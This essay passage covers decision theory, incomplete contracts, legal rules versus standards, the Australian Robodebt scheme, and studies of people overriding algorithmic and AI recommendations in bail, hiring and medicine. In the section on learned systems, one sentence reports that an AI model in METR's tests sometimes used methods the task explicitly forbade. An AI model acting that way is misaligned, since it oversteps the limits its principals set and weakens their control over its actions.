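Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from consistent preferences, set a similar limit on his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory is a version of the first. Taken literally, it would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one today. Savage thought this ridiculous and said nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He recommended the theory for *small worlds*, simplified problems in which a person can list the options and the states that matter.

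His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1, washing the saucer costs 0.2, and a rotten egg ruins everything in the bowl. If r is the chance that the egg is rotten, the expected values are:

- bowl: 6 × (1 − r)
- saucer: 6 × (1 − r) + 5 × r − 0.2, or 5.8 − r
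- throw away: 5

The cook should use the saucer if r is between 0.04 and 0.8. The calculation works because he has left out nearly everything else about the world, including whether his guest is allergic to eggs.

Savage, one of the founders of formal decision theory, admitted that he couldn't state criteria for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience, and that nobody could give complete and precise rules for it. He therefore agreed with the theory's critics about this step, which comes before the theory applies. That doesn't mean a program could never learn to make the choice.

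### Contingencies that nobody has thought of

A board that has never thought of strokes can't give a stroke any probability, even zero, because it would have to think of strokes to do so. It can, however, estimate how often something new turns up, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The board counts the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once in N past cases, then divides that count by N. The result is roughly the chance that the next case will be of a kind never seen before. If the board has noted the main complication in each of 1,000 files, and 30 complications appear only once, the chance is about 3%. The board should then expect about three surprises in the next hundred files, if the future resembles the past. This may persuade it to keep some time in reserve, but it doesn't indicate what the surprises will be.

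Economists have also tried to model people who are unaware of something. In the usual model, a person has a list of possible states of the world and knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that this model leaves no room for unawareness. They relied on four conditions:

1. If she is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
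2. She never knows that she is unaware of a particular thing.
3. If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. She knows anything that is true in every state.

Suppose she is unaware of strokes. By condition 3, she is unaware of being unaware of them. By condition 1, she doesn't know that she doesn't know of this unawareness. But condition 2 makes it true in every state that she doesn't know of it, so by condition 4 she knows that she doesn't know of it. This is a contradiction, so she can't be unaware of strokes or of anything else.

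Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided the problem in 2006 by using several lists of states, some more detailed than others. Someone who has never thought of strokes reasons with a list that doesn't mention them. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when she learns of a new possibility, she should keep the old probabilities in the same ratio. Suppose a board thinks there is a 60% chance that a man will go back to his family and a 40% chance that he will go back to his old friends. Then somebody points out that he may be deported. If the board gives this a 10% chance, the other chances become 54% and 36%.

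Economists can use these models to reason about questions such as whether a seller will tell a buyer of a risk the buyer hasn't considered, but the models don't help the board discover what it has missed. The economist has to write down the detailed list, so the model describes an unaware person from the viewpoint of someone who is aware. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the board also still has to pick the 10%.

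### Who decides what a contract leaves out

People who can't foresee everything often agree on who will decide what to do if something unexpected happens. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the economics of such agreements. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas being rotten. Some gaps arise because nobody thought of the event. The parties may leave others because the event is too unlikely to be worth a clause, because a court couldn't verify it, or because they expect to know more later.

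The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied the effects of gaps in contracts. In their theory, the owner of an asset is whoever may decide how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover. Who holds this right affects how hard people work beforehand, because it affects what they can bargain for afterwards.

Suppose a power station buys coal from the mine next door. The station's manager could spend 30 on adapting the boilers to this coal, which would add 50 to joint profits. The mine's manager could spend 10 on sorting the coal better, which would add 16. A court couldn't check either effort, so the contract requires neither. Assume that whoever owns the mine keeps the whole gain from their own effort, while the other manager gives up half of theirs in bargaining.

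| Owner of the mine | Station's manager gets | Mine's manager gets | Efforts made | Net joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine's manager | 25 for spending 30 | 16 for spending 10 | Sorting only | 6 |
| Station's manager | 50 for spending 30 | 8 for spending 10 | Boilers only | 20 |

The station's manager should own the mine, because his unwritten decisions matter more to joint profits.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat an AI system's objective as a contract with the same kinds of gap. They call errors in objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In an example they borrow, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for moving them. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows that courts and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and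 that she may lose money, work or reputation if she ignores them.

They suggest that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their objectives. They don't think anyone could simply install a list of norms, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, the mover should perhaps break the vase to save time, but the right action changes again if the patients think the vase is sacred.

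The comparison with ownership is less helpful. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the employee, so that he gains or loses from every decision the contract omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for a robot is to give it people's true utility function. But a designer who could do that would have written an objective without gaps.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawmakers face the same problem when they write rules for people they will never meet. In 1921 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an ideal code would "supply in advance for every conceivable situation the just and fitting rule", but he doubted that anyone could write one. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) quotes his description of the ideal code and criticises enthusiasts of algorithmic judges.

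The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this difficulty with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are unsettled for the same reason. When they banned vehicles, they wanted to keep cars from spoiling the quiet, but they had not considered how much quiet they would give up to let children enjoy toy cars. An unforeseen case can therefore require a new decision about which aim matters more, as well as a new rule.

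Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example of a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in a park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that a judge has to consider a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice of how much to specify as a question of cost. A *rule*, in his sense, gets its content before people act, such as a list of permitted vehicles. A *standard*, such as "no vehicle may disturb other visitors", gets most of its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to a case. If D is the extra cost of drafting the rule, N the number of cases and s the saving per case, the rule is worth drafting when

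D < N × s.

Suppose the list costs £20,000 to draft, and the park wardens' time costs £50 for each doubtful vehicle under the standard but only £10 under the list. The list saves £40 per case, so it recovers its drafting cost after 500 cases. A city that expects 2,000 cases would gain £60,000, while a village that expects 100 would lose £16,000.

The same test applies to each clause. A clause on bicycles that costs £1,000 and settles 1,500 cases saves £60,000. A clause on hovercraft costs as much and may save £40, so a sensible drafter leaves it out even if she has thought of hovercraft. If the list gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, at a cost of £200 each time, the saving falls to £30 per case and the list needs 667 cases to pay for itself. But Kaplow also counts the benefit to people who look up the law before acting. A cyclist can read a list at the gate, whereas under the standard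 she has to guess what a warden will think.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in 2017 that computers would make detailed law much cheaper to produce. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for his car, the road and the weather. Cheaper drafting does justify more clauses, but lawmakers still have to give the computer an aim, and they can't do that until they have decided, for example, whether quiet in a park matters more than letting children drive toy cars there.

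### The cost of discretion

Discretion may be a reasonable way to deal with surprises, but Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that it can make everyone worse off, even if the authority is well informed and means well. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want anybody to build on a flood plain. Once people have built there, however, the best policy is to protect them with dams, and people who expect this will build. The government could have prevented this with a ban or a believable promise never to build dams.

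Their main application was to inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. Let the social loss be the square of inflation plus four times unemployment, both in percentage points.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
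| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |

In this example, a central bank that is free to choose the inflation rate does best with 2%, whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 2%, so the loss is 24. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be 20. Better forecasts wouldn't help, because the bank already knows everything.

Binding the bank to a rule can do harm when something unexpected happens. Suppose that in a financial crisis, keeping to zero inflation would make the loss 40 points higher than it would be with discretion. With a crisis every 20 years, the rule is still better overall, because it reduces the loss by 4 points in each of the 19 ordinary years, or 76 in total. With a crisis every five years, it reduces the loss by only 16 points over the four ordinary years, so discretion is better. An escape clause for crises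 would help, but only if the bank couldn't call every disappointing year a crisis.

Central banks have ended up with a mixture. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that roughly matched the interest rates the United States Federal Reserve had set in the previous few years. If π is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which the economy's output is above its normal level, the recommended rate is

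2 + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y.

With inflation at 2% and output at its normal level, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 4%. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above normal, the rate is 7.5%. Taylor didn't want anyone to follow the formula mechanically. He gave the example of the stock market crash of October 1987, after which the Federal Reserve supplied banks with extra funds, although the formula doesn't include share prices. In a deep recession, with inflation at 1% and output 7% below normal, the formula gives a rate of −1%, which may not be practical.

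The Federal Reserve publishes the interest rates that several formulas of this kind produce, and then a committee votes on the actual rate. Taylor later argued that the Fed had helped cause the American housing boom by keeping rates well below those given by his formula in the early 2000s. Ben Bernanke, replying as the Fed's chairman, said that a version using forecast inflation instead of past inflation would have given rates close to the actual ones. The committee hasn't bound itself in Kydland and Prescott's sense, since it can depart from any formula. But because the formulas are published, critics can see when it departs from them and ask why.

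### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a mechanical procedure, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The procedure ignored the well-known contingency that a person's income can vary from one fortnight to the next. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains how it worked. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, and the person didn't supply further information, the system could raise a debt.

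A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | True figures | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
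| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The tax office's total, her own reports and the arithmetic were all correct.

Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't earn so steadily. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

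The system had started with a limited release. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide as a result.

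During the court case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. The judge called the affair a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission then investigated. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

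The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, one intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The other intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and said there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute the first two.

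In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. After the royal commission uncovered more evidence, victims obtained a further settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It gives about 125,000 people A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts the government cancelled or refunded.

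Even the compensation for robodebt victims needed a special rule. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, compensation for a false debt might have reduced the recipient's benefit.

### Rule, checks or law

In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) blame both an illegal method and the loss of human oversight. One way to separate these causes is to change one feature of the scheme at a time and see what happens to the invented worker.

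If the program had used her payslips for each fortnight, it would not have produced the false debt, even with nobody looking at her case, so automation alone didn't cause it. If the department had kept averaging but used it only to select cases for an officer to check, the payslips would again have cleared her. At an hour each, checking 20,000 cases a week would have occupied more than 500 full-time staff, and avoiding such work was much of the scheme's attraction.

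Parliament could also have made benefits depend on annual income. She would then have owed the A$5,850, but she would have been expected to live through six months of unemployment on wages she might already have spent. The scheme was both inaccurate and illegal because benefits legally depended on what she earned each fortnight, which the formula did not calculate.

Most of the fault seems to lie in treating an average as proof. Checks would have limited the damage, and several existed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging in individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. People had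 the discretion to stop Robodebt and didn't use it, so the case is poor evidence that official judgement reliably corrects bad formulas.

It is also a poor example of an unforeseen contingency, because a law that tests income fortnight by fortnight already allows for irregular work. The designers discarded a distinction that the law already made.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted the benefits agency to consult its frontline staff on new programmes. These measures all give someone who knows about an awkward case a chance to report it. Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt such schemes (*Access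 to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

### Learned systems and unlisted cases

Programs that learn from past cases cope well with new combinations of familiar facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts can be combined in about a billion ways, so 20,000 training files cover at most one combination in 50,000. The program estimates the rest from their resemblance to cases in the files. The New York bail program handled new defendants in this way. But if the data have no column for strokes, such a program cannot take them into account, any more than Burgess's table could.

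A program that learns from past cases can also fail when people act on its predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a program had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have created a kind of case missing from the records.

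Average accuracy doesn't show how a program handles cases that no rule clearly covers. Lucy describes a study in which a program predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%. The program worked from the court's published judgments, which the court wrote after reaching its decisions. Some of the cases were also presumably easy. A better test of novelty would be to train the program without any file that mentions, say, a stroke, and then test it on those files.

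Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that designers build decision tools for the general case, and that handling unforeseen events takes the practical wisdom of the person on the spot. For example, a program that plans the shortest delivery route will usually ignore where the driver wants to stop for lunch. Their claim that statistics can't capture this kind of knowledge now looks too strong, because a language model can take account of a driver's note about lunch, or a prison doctor's letter about a stroke, even if no one designed a form with a field for it. Its training text also includes a great deal about vases and how people feel when someone breaks them. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that some systems can also work out what matters in a new setting, at least when the setting gives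 clear feedback.

A language model may identify an unwritten term and still not follow it. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used methods that the task had explicitly forbidden. A model also can use only the information in the file or what it can look up, whereas a board member may notice at the hearing that a man can't lift his left arm.

A system that responds to any circumstance also encourages people to claim whatever circumstances will help them. If a benefits agency let a language model cancel debts whenever it read a convincing explanation, honest claimants would benefit, but some people would learn which explanations worked, much as builders on the flood plain learned to expect dams. The agency could limit this by asking for evidence. The invented worker could send her last payslip and a letter saying that she lost her job halfway through the year. A language model could easily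 see why the average was wrong, but if the agency had authorised it only to check the arithmetic, she would still get the debt notice.

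## Do people improve on a formal recommendation?

A person *overrides* a mechanical procedure when they depart from its recommendation in a particular case. An officer at the benefits agency who read the worker's letter, for instance, could cancel the debt that the formula had produced. In the best-known example, from Meehl, a table puts Professor Glotz's chance of going to the cinema this Friday at 90%, but anyone who knows that he has broken his leg should put it close to zero.

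As Meehl argued, someone has to count how often experts are right when they make such exceptions. An expert who recognises real exceptions may also see exceptions where there are none.

Suppose one case in a hundred contains a broken leg, and the table is always wrong about those cases and right about 90% of the others. An expert notices nine out of ten of the broken legs, but he also thinks he sees one in 5% of the ordinary cases. In 1,000 cases, he overrides the table for 9 real broken legs and about 50 imagined ones. The overrides for real broken legs each correct a mistake. The other 50 turn 45 correct predictions into mistakes and happen to correct 5 mistakes. Overall, he makes 31 more mistakes than the table would have made alone. To do as well as the table, he could imagine a broken leg in only about 11 of the 990 ordinary cases.

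The rarer real exceptions are, the fewer false ones it takes for an expert's overrides to make decisions worse overall. Meehl's example also makes exceptions look easy to recognise, because a plaster cast is unmistakable. A parole officer who overrides a table because a prisoner seems sincere has much weaker evidence.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores from a points system and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, the judge could consider only whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

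A judge may overrule a score just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested. A judge who ranks defendants as the score does will get the same result as the score, however strict she is, and a judge who ranks them better will get a lower rate of misconduct. (The outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, as in every bail study. Because cases reached the judges more or less by chance, the researchers could estimate these outcomes from the records of the judges who released the most people.)

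On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. At the average release rate of 83%, that is about 20 more people committing misconduct for every 1,000 defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% beat the score. They were about as strict as their colleagues and had similar politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups used the facts in the score in much the same way, but differed in how they used the rest of the report, which might mention that a defendant was homeless, or that an official thought he was a danger to a witness.

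To check this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts behind the score. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges, like all 29 of Goldberg's clinicians, did worse than theirs.

The worse judges gave too much weight to an address in another state and too little to the officials' warnings. After hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, they also overreacted by jailing more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they gave demographic factors such as race much more importance than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had money, which is relevant to setting bail.

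These figures depend heavily on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Other ways of making the estimates gave results similar to the main one. But the estimates for single judges were mostly too rough to show which judges were in the 10%, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

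The study also provides little evidence about what a judge might learn by talking to a defendant, because the judges usually made up their minds from the report before the video hearing. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked a question.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Managers who interview job applicants have a better chance to notice something the formula has missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

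The firms gave new workers several weeks of paid training, but half left within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. (An earlier version of the research put the gain at about 15%.) The test therefore helped even though managers could ignore it.

To find out whether the managers' exceptions helped too, Hoffman and colleagues looked at each person hired and counted one exception for every rejected applicant with a better colour. Suppose a manager has five jobs to fill from 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants, and she hires three greens, one yellow and one red. She has passed over 7 greens to hire the yellow, and 7 greens and 5 yellows to hire the red, which makes 19 exceptions. She could have made at most 70, by hiring all four reds and one yellow, so her exception rate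 is 19/70, or 27%. The average rate in the study, which covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires after the test began, was 22%.

The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their workers left, even when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and allowed for the applicants' ratings. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so most often should have hired the best workers. Where the firms recorded output per hour, the researchers also found no sign that overruling the test more often went with higher output, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

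The researchers could not see which applicants had turned down a job, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had refused would look as if she had ignored the test. She might also work somewhere that people were keen to leave anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this, but a trial that gave discretion to some managers at random would be more convincing. The result also does not show that every exception was a mistake. If a manager's first few exceptions were well chosen and her next twenty were poor, a firm would do better to limit exceptions than to forbid them.

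### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

In an experiment, researchers can control what each person knows. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from real patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the chance of each condition, or both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

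The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimate with a radiologist's would have had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's estimate didn't include. Some of it came from the patient's history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4% when they saw it.

Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to it but did not reduce their average error. It improved their accuracy when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It reduced their accuracy when the AI's estimate was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out.

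Extra information shouldn't make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, because she can give it the weight it deserves. Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. She sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. The AI then flags the patient, based only on the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 43%. If she treats it as a second piece of evidence as strong as the first, the odds become 9 to 4, a chance of 69%, and she may order treatment the patient doesn't need.

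In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its benefit, while double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI. They calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimate with their own judgement properly, it would be worth showing it to them in many more cases.

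### What 106 experiments found

Radiology is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI. The experiments gave 370 results on tasks from diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to compare such different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, adjusted slightly for small samples. If people with an AI average 70 on a test, the AI alone averages 73 and the spread is 13, *g* is −3/13, or about −0.23.

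Across the 370 comparisons, people working with an AI did a little worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They still did much better than people working without an AI (g = 0.64).

| Type of task or experiment | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
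| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be chance, although the difference in results between creative tasks and choices is probably real. The average also hides real differences between experiments, which account for about 98% of the variation among the results. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores tends to favour whichever was lucky, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

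The last two rows of the table are the most informative. In over 95% of the systems, the final decision was made by a person, who had to judge when to trust the AI. One experiment used the same set-up for fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. The last row below is my calculation of what a person would score if she always knew whether she or the AI was right, assuming they make mistakes independently.

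| Share correct | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 88% | 95% |

On the same assumption, only one of the two, the person or the AI, was right in about 48% of the hotel reviews. People sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69%. In the bird task, they sided with the right one about 86% of the time, while always trusting themselves would have been right only 61% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on themselves. These figures fit that explanation, but nobody tested it by varying people's skill.

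Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

### Practice with feedback

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers that reported the experiments. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the right answer after each case. Only ten of the studies gave any of this *outcome feedback*.

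With feedback, people using an AI scored slightly above the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.12), and without it they scored slightly below (g = −0.17). The model's estimate of the difference is 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69), so it may not be real. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

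None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that their results are tentative and that only such experiments could establish the cause. Goldberg's judges still did worse than a simple formula after long practice with feedback, which is a reason for caution. But they were learning to read the profiles, and learning when to distrust an adviser may be easier.

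Many professionals also get worse feedback than the participants did. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient, and a bail judge can't find out how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

### Doctors with language models

In two more recent trials, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested whether doctors did better with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In the first, from 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who had only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In the second, from 2025, 92 doctors worked out how to manage patients' care. Using GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone. The doctors therefore benefited from GPT-4 in one of the two trials,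 and did not clearly improve on its score in either.

Two larger studies took place in ordinary clinics. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a program based on GPT-4o in 15 clinics in Nairobi, over nearly 40,000 visits. The program checked the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged likely mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program, but patients did not clearly recover better. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

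In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, whereas two would normally read them all. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new arrangement found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

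Both clinical studies suggest that AI can help professionals. Neither had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show whether the professionals improved on it. The studies also differed from most of the laboratory experiments in how they used AI. The Nairobi program commented after clinicians had formed their own view, and the Swedish one directed radiologists' time to the images that needed it most.

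GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models now. If newer models outperform doctors by more on a task, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that doctors who overrule them will do more harm than these trials indicate. It also suggests that doctors will gain more from having access to these models than they did from the older ones.

### Trusting too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means following a recommendation that should be rejected, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that should be followed. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

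The bail judges mostly made the opposite error, overruling a score that was better than their own judgement. Telling people to trust the procedure more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Helping them tell good advice from bad, as the better judges could, is more useful.

People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright argues that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who followed a recommendation to release a defendant can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

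Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a contested election, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The judges went back to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Ignoring the score had become riskier for the judges during the campaign, although the score was no more accurate than before.

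### Skills that fade

Someone who usually accepts a program's answer gets less practice at finding her own. Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the drawbacks of automated decisions, along with fatigue and complacency, and colonoscopy now provides some evidence of it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using an AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

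This was not a randomised trial. After the AI was introduced, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, and the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In Nairobi the clinicians set off fewer serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they learned from the program. A tool that comments after people have decided may preserve their skill better than one that shows them where to look.

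Loss of skill matters most when a person is supposed to catch the program's mistakes. A doctor who can no longer find growths on her own won't notice when the AI misses one, and her record with the AI will look excellent as long as the AI works.

### When a person adds something

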